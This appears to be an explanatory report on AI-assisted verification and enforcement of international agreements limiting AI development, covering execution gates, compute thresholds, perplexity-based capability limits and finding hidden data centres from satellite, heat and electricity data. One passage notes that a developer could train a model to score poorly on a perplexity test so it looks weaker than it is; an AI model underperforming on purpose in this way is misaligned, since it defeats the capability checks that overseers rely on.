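# Using AI to monitor international agreements and block prohibited actions before they happen

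## What it means to monitor an agreement and to block an action at execution

International agreements limit what states may do with weapons, dangerous materials and, in recent proposals, artificial intelligence (AI). States seldom trust each other to keep to these limits, so many agreements include ways to check compliance, and some include penalties for breaches. Under newer proposals, AI systems would also monitor data on electricity use, computing, shipments and payments to detect attempts at prohibited actions and stop them before they take effect.

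AI is appealing for this work partly because monitoring produces so much data. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and VERTIC, a London centre for treaty verification, noted that even the United States struggled to use all its monitoring data in time, and that skilled people still had to analyse it. Software can now do much of that analysis. The most detailed proposals concern agreements on AI development itself, because advanced AI depends on expensive, specialised chips that few companies can make.

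### Checking, punishing and blocking

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement. Monitoring is the gathering, such as photographing a site by satellite, recording tremors with a seismometer, or sending inspectors to count missiles. Judging compliance is a separate and often political step. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, describe how Washington and Moscow each collected data on the other's forces and then decided for itself whether the other side complied. The data could stay ambiguous after careful analysis, and the judgment sometimes depended on politics. Better AI analysis of sensor data improves monitoring, but someone still has to take responsibility for judging compliance.

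Enforcement is anything that makes a breach impossible, stops it, or penalizes it. *Compliance mechanisms for disarmament treaties* (Dorn and Scott, 2000) also separates verification from the means of stopping violations or responding to them. An agreement can lack enforcement altogether. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page AI safety accord at the White House. The accord states no consequences for a signatory that ignores it, according to *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026). *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (Atlantic Council, 2026) argues that such an accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

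An execution gate is a control that an action must pass before it can take effect. An engine limiter that keeps a car from speeding is a gate, unlike a speeding fine, which is a penalty imposed afterward. The difference matters most while the facts are in dispute. A gate makes the party that wants to act wait until somebody approves the action, whereas a system of penalties lets an accused party keep what it gained until the others agree to act.

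Research on AI agreements covers verification in much more depth than enforcement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) excludes enforcement from its scope. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), named after the most common kind of AI chip, covers ways to shut down a facility but not how states should respond once they have detected a violation.

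### A secret training run

AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic that AI needs. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres, which are buildings with the necessary power supply, cooling and network links. Training produces an AI model by using the chips to adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs improve. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Both use compute, the processing capacity of the chips. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second.

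*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty that uses these units. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work towards AI far more capable than humans. The draft sets one H100-equivalent, the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, at 989 trillion FLOP per second. It bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

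Suppose that a state signs such an agreement and then secretly assembles 10,000 H100-equivalents in an undeclared hall. By Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate the hall draws about 10 megawatts. If the chips reach half their top speed, a plausible figure for training, the state crosses the limit after

10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.5) ≈ 202,000 seconds,

or about 56 hours. On 16 H100-equivalents, the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, the same run would take about four years. In a variant of the example the state uses a declared data centre and lies about what the chips are doing.

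### From sensing to appeal

A system that blocks actions has to run through a loop of six steps. The most explicit designs for the middle steps come from software that controls AI agents (programs that take actions on their own) inside companies, so applying them to treaties is an extrapolation.

1. **Sense.** Instruments and records supply the raw data. An electricity meter shows a steady 10-megawatt load, or a customs file shows a shipment of chips.
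2. **Classify.** A model estimates whether the pattern matches a prohibited action. It can raise a false alarm, flagging a permitted action, or it can miss a prohibited one.
3. **Decide.** A rule turns the estimate into a verdict. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) contrasts two kinds of rule. One adds up weighted scores, so that a good result on one check can make up for a bad result on another. The other demands that every mandatory check pass. Under the first, a data centre with a long clean record might start a run without proof of what it is training; under the second it could not.
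4. **Block or release.** The gate refuses the action or lets it through. *Faramesh* (2026) lists what this takes: a standard description of the action, so that a permission covers that action and no other; a decision procedure that gives the same answer to the same input; and no route around the gate.
5. **Record.** In *ZeroGate* (2026), the gate compares a signed approval with the outgoing request and marks the approval as used before releasing the request. For a training licence, such a record would keep a state from starting two runs on one permission.
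6. **Appeal.** The blocked party contests the decision. Existing treaties mostly urge the parties to consult, and a few allow referral to the International Court of Justice. Those procedures are slow, which is tolerable when the accused can carry on in the meantime. A gate that wrongly stops a data centre does damage every day that the appeal lasts.

Someone must also decide in advance whether the gate allows or blocks an action when it breaks or cannot tell whether the action is prohibited. When a customer pays by card, for example, the bank's software estimates the risk of fraud before the bank approves or declines the payment. If the connection to the bank drops, the shop can fail open, which means accepting the card and settling later, but it bears the loss if the card is bad. Refusing the payment, or failing closed, avoids that loss but turns away honest customers.

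*Trust Is Not a Score* adopts a fail-closed rule, which blocks an action if a mandatory check fails or its result is unknown. Das (2026), in *EU AI Act & Global AI Laws*, a draft technical standard by a single author, would apply the same rule to AI legislation, so that an action has no effect if its authority is missing, outdated or revoked, instead of only triggering a warning. Under this rule, service is lost whenever a clock or a network fails. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, therefore pre-authorises a few emergency actions, such as stopping motion or calling for human help, and otherwise fails closed.

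Deciding what a gate should do during an outage is harder between states than in a shop. If the gate fails open and allows every action, a violator has a reason to cause an outage, but if it fails closed and blocks every action, anyone who can cause an outage can halt lawful work in another country.

### Four channels

Data about a prohibited action, and chances to stop it, come through four channels.

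| Channel | What can be observed | Who holds the data | Where an action could be stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Large, steady electricity use; waste heat | Utilities, grid operators, satellite operators | Power cut to the site |
| Compute | Number and location of chips; signs of what they are running | Data-centre operators, cloud firms, chip makers | Chip lock that withholds or limits processing |
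| Logistics | Movement of chips and chip-making machines from factory to installation | Manufacturers, freight companies, customs offices | Customs hold or refused export |
| Finance | Payments for chips, buildings, power and cloud services | Banks, payment networks, sellers | Refused payment |

Proposals use some of these channels more than others. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a registry of chip locations, five include monitoring of power consumption and only two include financial intelligence. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes filling part of that gap by adapting anti-money-laundering checks to look for rogue data centres and hidden training runs.

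Firms inside the country under suspicion hold much of the data, and the utility that supplies the secret hall may answer to the government that built it. The points of control have a similar weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort in a monitored facility, where the operator can cut power to every chip from a single point. In an undeclared hall, nobody outside the state can do this. Unless the chips themselves contain a lock, outsiders have to act earlier, at the sale, the payment or the border.

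### The argument for gates

The case for blocking prohibited actions at execution rests on six premises:

1. Some actions cannot be undone, so later punishment comes too late.
2. These actions need inputs that pass through few points.
3. Monitors can recognise the actions at those points in time and with tolerable error.
4. Violators cannot easily bypass the gates.
5. The other parties can hold whoever runs the gates to the agreed rules.
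6. The states whose cooperation is needed will accept the gates.

If premise 1 is false, gates are an expensive substitute for ordinary penalties. If premise 2, 3 or 4 is false, the gates do not work. If the first four premises are true but premise 5 is false, the system is itself dangerous. If premise 6 is false, nobody will build the system.

### When later punishment is enough

Premise 1 depends on how three times compare. Let D be the time it takes to detect a breach, R the time other states need to agree on a response and make it work, and H the time from the start of the breach to irreversible harm. Responding after detection is enough whenever D + R is less than H.

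Monitoring was enough in the case of the Krasnoyarsk radar. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed large early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward, so that neither side could use them to direct a nationwide missile defence. In the early 1980s the United States detected such a radar being built in Siberia at a site that broke this rule, and raised the matter in the treaty's consultative commission in 1983. The Soviet Union at first called the radar a space-tracking station, but eventually admitted the violation and returned to compliance. Podvig and Woolf judge that the radar could not have contributed meaningfully to the defence of Soviet territory, so the years of dispute did little military damage.

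Nuclear material leaves far less time. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimates that a prepared state could turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, and low-enriched uranium in 3 to 12 months. Even so, the agency's inspections aim to "detect and deter" and do not physically block anything. The IAEA describes itself as an auditor whose work also serves as a warning system. If states accept inspections that don't block for bomb material, premise 1 cannot hold for every dangerous activity.

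The nuclear system has a weakness in R, however. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's planning rule that detection time should roughly match conversion time. D is then about as long as conversion, so the response has to fit into the time the violator still needs for transport and assembly. UNIDIR and VERTIC add that economic sanctions usually take too long to enforce arms control, and that a permanent member of the Security Council can veto any measure. In 1993 the United States brought satellite images to the Council as evidence of North Korean violations. The Council did not act on them, and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons years later. A gate is attractive partly because states agree on the refusal beforehand, when no particular country stands accused.

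In the running example, H is the disputed quantity. Nothing irreversible happens when the secret run crosses 10²⁴ FLOP after 56 hours. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models that anyone can download, were trained with four to five times as much compute. If the state stopped at that level, the others could demand deletion of the model and impose sanctions, and the world would be little worse off. Scher and colleagues object that nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous system, and that once one exists, governments would have to control every use of it as well as all further training. Scher and colleagues therefore set the limit low and accept that it will also stop harmless runs. On this view, Premise 1 holds because of uncertainty about which run is the dangerous one, not because each breach does lasting harm.

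The threat of punishment will deter the state from starting, roughly, if the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain. With even odds of detection, the penalty has to be more than twice the gain. UNIDIR and VERTIC stress that imperfect verification still deters, since a violator can never be sure of staying hidden, but that it does little against a party willing to bear the consequences. Superintelligent AI would be an extreme case. Scher and colleagues think it might give its owner unrivalled economic and military power, if the owner could control it. A state that expects this also expects to be beyond punishment once it succeeds, so only a penalty that arrives before the run ends can deter it. Ordinary sanctions keep most of their deterrent effect on a government that expects only a better commercial model. Experts disagree about which expectation is right, so this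 part of premise 1 can be no more certain than their forecasts.

Even where the premise holds, a gate that acts within seconds is not always necessary. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes nearly eight months on 10,000 H100-equivalents at half speed, and a little over three weeks on 100,000. If monitors find the hall early, people have time to examine the evidence and order a power cut, though the state may save the half-trained model and resume elsewhere. An agreement can also lengthen H directly. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states dismantled existing chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They reject that option as too costly, and so accept a shorter warning time. Immediate refusal matters more at the earlier steps, because chips that have cleared customs can be in an unknown warehouse the same day.

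## The rules to be enforced and the thresholds they set

A customs officer needs a rule to decide which shipments of chips to refuse, and software that does the officer's job needs that rule in exact form. Arms control treaties often use numerical limits. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, for example, capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues cite that treaty as a precedent for their draft agreement on AI and argue that a numerical cap avoids disputes about what a vaguer phrase means.

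Governments would most like to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. A gate at the start of training has to allow or block it without that information, so Scher and colleagues limit compute as a stand-in for ability.

### Limits on compute

The draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit used in the secret hall example, and lets anyone train a model below 10²² FLOP without permission. Between the two thresholds, the developer has to submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute in advance. The run can start only after an American and a Chinese inspector at the site have both approved it in writing. This is an execution gate that fails closed, with people making the decision. Similarly, if inspectors cannot get enough assurance about what a group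 of chips is doing, the operator has to turn the chips off.

A separate limit covers post-training, the further training of a finished model, for instance to improve its programming. The draft bans post-training above 10²³ FLOP and counts all training of models that predate the agreement as post-training. By mid-2025 developers had already made between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of these are public and nobody can recall them, but states could still stop people from making large changes to them. The draft leaves open whether successive rounds of post-training on one model count together toward the limit. If they do not, a developer could split a large change into steps of 9 × 10²² FLOP, although the inspectors would have to approve each step.

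Counting FLOP requires a rule because chips can work with numbers of different precision. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. The draft counts the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot hide part of a run by changing the number format. The format still affects how long a run takes. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP with 8-bit numbers and four years with 16-bit numbers.

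The hardware rule uses the same 16-chip threshold. States must place any larger set of chips in a declared facility within 120 days, register it, and update the register every 90 days. Chips belong to one set if they share a site, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on a job. The last condition covers a developer who spreads 100 chips over ten flats and connects them through ordinary internet lines. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, so hobbyists are unlikely to cross either threshold by accident.

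Other proposals set much higher limits. Koopmanschap and Barten compare MIRI's figures with those in three proposals from 2025: *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues. Some of the proposals also limit processing speed, and the table shows those limits as approximate numbers of H100s.

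| Proposal | Training needs monitoring or a licence above | Training banned above | Processing speed needs monitoring or a licence above | Processing speed banned above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for post-training) | 16 H100s | No figure |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No figure | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (100 H100s) | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second (10,000 H100s) |
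| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (1,000 H100s) | 10²⁰ FLOP per second (100,000 H100s) |

The secret hall of 10,000 H100-equivalents would pass MIRI's limit after 56 hours and Al Ramiah and colleagues' limit after 23 days, but it would take more than six years to pass the other two. It would breach the limits on speed as soon as its owner switched it on, because it has about ten times the capacity at which Aguirre requires a licence and a hundred times the capacity at which Miotti and colleagues do.

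The two kinds of limit therefore suit different points of enforcement. A customs office can count chips and add up their speed before any training begins, but the total computation used in training grows during the run, and only someone who can monitor the data centre can tell when it exceeds the limit.

The threshold also determines how much existing practice an agreement forbids. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. The two strictest bans would stop developers from repeating those runs. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would allow training with up to a hundred times as much compute as 10²⁵ FLOP.

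### How efficiency erodes a fixed limit

Researchers keep finding better algorithms and data for training. Better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year.

Assume, for the sake of an example, that this rate continues. After t years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP produces a model as capable as one that would take

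10²⁴ × 3ᵗ FLOP

with today's methods. After three years that is 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer who obeyed MIRI's limit exactly could then build a model that Al Ramiah and colleagues' higher limit would have ruled out at the start. After a little more than six years, 10²⁴ FLOP would do the work of 10²⁷ today. On this assumption, the thousandfold gap between the strictest and loosest bans is worth only about six years of progress.

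Regulators could hold the permitted capability constant by cutting every threshold to a third each year. After three years the ban would start at 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, which the secret hall could reach in about two hours. The threshold for registering hardware would fall from 16 H100-equivalents to 0.6, so the authorities would have to track individual chips. Scher and colleagues warn that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

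Under MIRI's draft treaty, the head of the technical body can lower a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it, so the older, looser threshold returns if either withholds approval.

Koopmanschap and Barten point to a second trend, in hardware. More powerful chips fit the same compute into a smaller building, and new training methods can spread a run across distant sites with slow connections. These advances make a given threshold harder to enforce, even if it is still set at the right level.

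The rate of three is uncertain, and progress can come in jumps. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the model design behind today's chatbots, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. Steady progress would give regulators time to lower the thresholds, but a jump like this might come with little warning.

The example may also overstate the erosion. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of its own plan estimates that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If many improvements pay off only in very large runs, a developer limited to 10²⁴ FLOP gains less than the calculation implies. The parties to an agreement would have to address this immediately, because the extent to which progress depends on scale determines how fast the thresholds have to fall.

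### Limits measured by perplexity

Regulators could avoid this problem by measuring the model itself. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 23 November that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI had proposed perplexity as a shared metric for such limits. A week later OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

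Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each token (a word or part of a word), assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If pᵢ is the probability that it gave to the i-th token that actually appeared, then its loss (its average error) and its perplexity over N tokens are

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss.

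A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

Perplexity has a clear advantage over FLOP as a rule for a gate. If researchers discover a more efficient training method, the model's score improves, so the limit accounts for the discovery without amendment. Developers already track loss during training, so an inspector could in principle stop a run when the score reached the agreed figure. But the parties would first have to agree on the test text and keep it out of the training data, and scores are not directly comparable between models that divide text into tokens differently.

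Perplexity also doesn't capture some of what makes a model capable. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, which can make it a much better programmer without making it better at predicting text. A company at the perplexity limit could therefore keep improving its models this way. A developer near the limit also has a reason to cheat, and could train a model to predict the test text poorly so that it looks weaker than it is.

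These weaknesses are serious for a treaty between rivals, who have strong reasons to exploit them. They matter less if companies use perplexity as one warning sign among several. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, the education researcher Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That goes too far, because a movable limit can still constrain a developer, but only if someone else decides when to move it.

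### Plan A and its moving ceiling

A ceiling on capability is also central to *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from AI Futures Project that recommends what it calls Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. It would have arrived in 2030 if governments had done nothing.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten by a contributor to the project, describes a design in which the two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones. The project expects them to find 98.5 per cent of the existing chips. The governments then move the chips to declared data centres, and each side's auditors can inspect the other side's centres. Equipment that reports what the chips are doing would take one or two years to develop. Existing companies continue to train and sell models in these data centres,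 under a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same time and rate.

American and Chinese agencies regulate their own companies, with no world regulator above them. Each government relies on its access to the other's data centres to check that the other's agency is doing its job. The participating countries also limit growth in their production of computing hardware and robots to fourfold a year.

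The timetable begins with a deal in the late 2020s. In the early 2030s governments raise the ceiling quickly, and in the mid-2030s they pause at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans. Researchers then use these models to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Around 2040, if researchers have solved alignment, governments give AI systems the final say over a few matters, such as the launch of nuclear weapons, and the development of superintelligence follows.

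Plan A has an end date partly because it predicts that its controls will weaken. Arms control agreements break down, and Astral Codex Ten cites New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, which expired in 2026. The project calculates that a state which hid the missing 1.5 per cent of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous run might eventually fit on a university laboratory's hardware, which any state could hide. MIRI's draft addresses the same problem by restricting research and lowering thresholds for as long as necessary. Plan A also slows algorithmic progress, but mainly tries to finish alignment work before the controls fail. Its ceiling still needs a capability test that both governments trust, and the weaknesses of perplexity suggest that they would struggle to agree on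 one.

### Bans on dangerous research

Rules about research are even harder to turn into a test. MIRI's draft restricts research that would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence or undermine verification. Some listed items are fairly concrete, such as the design of more efficient AI chips. Others depend on whether a training method would "significantly" raise a model's abilities or "dramatically" cut the compute it needs. A technique for training medical models on less data might be a permitted application or a banned general method, and two experts reading the same paper could disagree about which. The draft leaves such cases to a special division of the technical body, which decides whether restricted research is monitored or banned.

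Ideas also cannot be inspected at a border, so the draft relies on interviews with researchers, records of where they work, and auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. However, they also estimate that 70,000 people attend the top conferences. These measures may deter researchers or expose them afterwards, but they do not block an experiment when someone tries it.

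One part of the ban does require approval in advance. Training runs above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors check the code against it. Any technique not on the list fails, so inspectors don't have to judge whether it is dangerous, but harmless new techniques also have to wait for approval. Nobody checks the code for runs below 10²² FLOP, and if efficiency triples each year, a run of the same size will achieve 27 times as much after three years.

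Whereas MIRI's draft forbids anyone to publish or teach banned research, Plan A requires AI companies to open their research to the public, so that other countries can see dangerous methods and press for a ban. Practices that are "generally agreed to be unsafe" by a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power, become illegal everywhere. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that bargaining power then decides what is safe, which makes the deal only a means for the well-informed use of force. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project answers a related criticism by saying that regulators would ban only egregiously dangerous directions and that research transparency would cover the evidence behind each decision. Open evidence would make a ban easier to contest, but a gate cannot apply the standard until the governments have finished bargaining and written down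 the result.

Open publication of research also affects the compute limits. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant argues that free publication will probably produce an algorithm efficient enough to make modest hardware dangerous, and wants penalties for spreading such knowledge. Someone defending Plan A replies that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. Another participant points out that secrecy would not make the deal stable either, because if only the American and Chinese governments had such an algorithm, each could run it without the other's knowledge.

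## Finding hidden data centres from images, heat and electricity use

A limit on hardware works only for sites that the other parties know about. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists two violations that monitors have to detect, unauthorised AI development and unauthorised data centres. Inspectors can count the chips in a declared data centre, but to find a secret one, monitors depend on signs that are hard to hide, mainly waste heat, electricity demand and earlier construction work.

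### What shows from outside

Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which the building must remove. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which describes how the group compiles its public catalogue of large AI data centres, lists three features that together distinguish these buildings from warehouses and factories. Cooling units, which are boxes with fans on top, stand around the building or on its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, form a row along the walls. A nearby substation connects the site to the grid, though in China the substation is often inside a plain rectangular building with cables coming out.

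The cooling units also give a rough measure of size. Epoch AI counts them, measures their fans and estimates their capacity from the specifications of hundreds of products. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. The group expects about four in five of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

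Larger errors come from misreading the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch's analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside, although Epoch expects that design to become less practical as chips draw more power. Amazon isn't trying to hide anything, so monitors would probably have more difficulty with a government that was deliberately concealing its data centres.

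A data centre's construction is easier to follow than its operation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with its builder's press releases. The builder announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the frame seems to have neared completion only around August. Images from this stage can also show details that the roof later covers, such as how many rows of equipment the foundations will hold. Even free, coarse images can show land being cleared. Janosov's *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers* found a detectable change marking construction at 19 sites in data from the European Sentinel-2 satellites. But land cleared for a data centre looks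 much the same as land cleared for a warehouse.

Infrared images can show whether a finished building is running. SatVu (2025), a company that sells such images, released one of a bitcoin-mining centre in Texas that was detailed enough to show the cooling systems and substations. Warmth alone is ambiguous because satellites measure surface temperature and buildings have hot surfaces, as Masley points out in a critique of research on data centres and land temperature. The Pulitzer Center describes how journalists at Amenaza Roboto dealt with this problem at a data centre in Pando, Uruguay, whose address they already knew. They compared satellite readings from the years before it existed with readings from the years after it opened, using a nearby postal depot and textile warehouse as controls. The analysis used more than 32,000 readings over 25 years.

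Electricity records can help identify hidden data centres because chips in steady use draw nearly the same power at night as during the day, while most commercial buildings draw less. Software can divide each customer's average load by its peak load and flag large customers whose ratio is close to 1. It will also flag cold stores, telephone exchanges, cryptocurrency mines and factories that run around the clock.

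### Recognising a data centre with software

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier to identify data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the test sample and missed every one below. The sample contained only four of these smaller sites, with capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

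The four misses are weak evidence that the classifier cannot recognise small data centres, because one that recognised half of them would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The perfect score on large sites is also limited evidence. If a classifier finds all n sites in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. With thirty large sites, that would be 10 per cent, but Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many there were. The sample also included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real cut-off could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt threshold is based on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

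Recognising a data centre in an image is easier than searching a country for one. Koopmanschap and Barten regard satellites as a useful first filter for sites above 10 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists is more doubtful, warning that even much larger data centres may look too generic to find unless analysts already know where to look. The two views differ less than they seem to, because a detection rate measures only the share of data centres that the software recognises. A search also depends on how many warehouses the software flags by mistake, and Koopmanschap and Barten give no figure for that.

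Epoch's catalogue is the best public test of how well a real search works. By 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten had put an earlier version's coverage at 15 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips, so more effort evidently finds more sites. But most of these discoveries began with a news story, a company statement or an existing database. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's analysts searched images of the county and quickly recognised the buildings. A secret site would offer fewer such leads, and most of the catalogue covers the United States, where many local governments put permits online.

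Treaty monitors cannot yet rely on software alone to find hidden data centres. The Federation of American Scientists describes automated detection of data centres as mainly conceptual, partly because a model would need a great many training images. Nuclear monitoring also lacks labelled training images. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States have plenty of satellite images but find them extremely hard to label, since a car may take up only one or two pixels. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reports that no automatic method can establish whether a suspected site is making nuclear weapons, though it expects the growing supply of paired optical and heat images to help. Better models should speed up the search for large sites but can help much less with small ones, which may have no recognisable features in an image.

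### From 100,000 chips to 100

Koopmanschap and Barten analyse how each signal changes as a site shrinks. The table combines their findings with the time each site would need, at half its top speed, to complete the runs forbidden by the strictest and loosest bans in the previous section.

| H100-equivalents | Steady load | Cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide above that load | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
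|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | Large cooling plant | No estimate | 5.6 hours | 7.7 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 | 56 hours | 6.4 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Between the figures above and below | 23 days | 64 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 | 7.7 months | 640 years |

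A data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents produces strong signals of every kind, but at 10,000 its electricity load begins to blend in with others. The estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres is a 70 per cent interval and probably an undercount, since it misses many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories also draw power around the clock, as do at least 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some using hundreds of megawatts. Cooling equipment can still make the site stand out. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to roughly 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. Ten thousand H100s fit in about 2,000 square metres, and a tall array of towers beside a building that small is odd enough to justify a closer look.

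Sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents lack that clue. They draw about 1 megawatt, and cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, so they use air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital, hotel or supermarket. This physical explanation makes the cut-off in Clymer's results more credible than the four misses alone would. Aerial photographs, which show detail down to centimetres, may still distinguish some of these sites from neighbouring buildings.

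A data centre of 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre container. Its cooling units are a type found on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings, and it uses no more electricity than a mid-size business, of which the United States has millions. Neither satellite images nor electricity records would therefore identify it.

Detection from outside therefore suits the loose limits much better than the strict ones. To finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year, a violator needs about 64,000 H100-equivalents, and a site that large is hard to overlook unless its owner hides it well. But a violator could break the 10²⁴ FLOP ban in MIRI's draft in under eight months with a container of 100 chips, which is much easier to overlook. The draft's threshold for registering hardware is even lower, at 16 chips.

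Technical progress makes detection even harder. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation chips can do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt hall could hold about 40,000 H100-equivalents after three years. If the compute needed for a given capability also kept falling by two-thirds a year, 10 megawatts would by then achieve about 110 times as much as today.

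A violator can also spread the work across many small sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 chips split among 20 data centres of 5,000 each, linked for a single training run. Each centre would draw about 6 megawatts, the same as 5,500 American homes, which is below the level at which Clymer's classifier succeeded. Even if the split raised the cost of the run by 30 per cent, a determined state could afford it. Scher and Thiergart conclude that monitors should mainly track the chips themselves from the factory onwards, and search for buildings as a supplement.

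### Which methods need consent

Monitors can use satellites to photograph a country without its government's permission. Researchers at the Federation of American Scientists found more than 100 suspected missile silos under construction in western China using commercial satellite images and no secret intelligence, according to Good Authority. Monitors can also get public records and tips from informants without the government's agreement.

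Aircraft and drones capture more detail but need access to the country's airspace, which the state can refuse. Getting electricity records requires cooperation from a utility that may answer to the suspected government, and the records would not cover a site with its own generators. Instruments that detect vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions must be placed close to the building. They can help confirm a suspicion, particularly about an underground site, but cannot be used to search a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect intercepted internet traffic to reveal little, because the heavy exchange of data during training stays inside the site.

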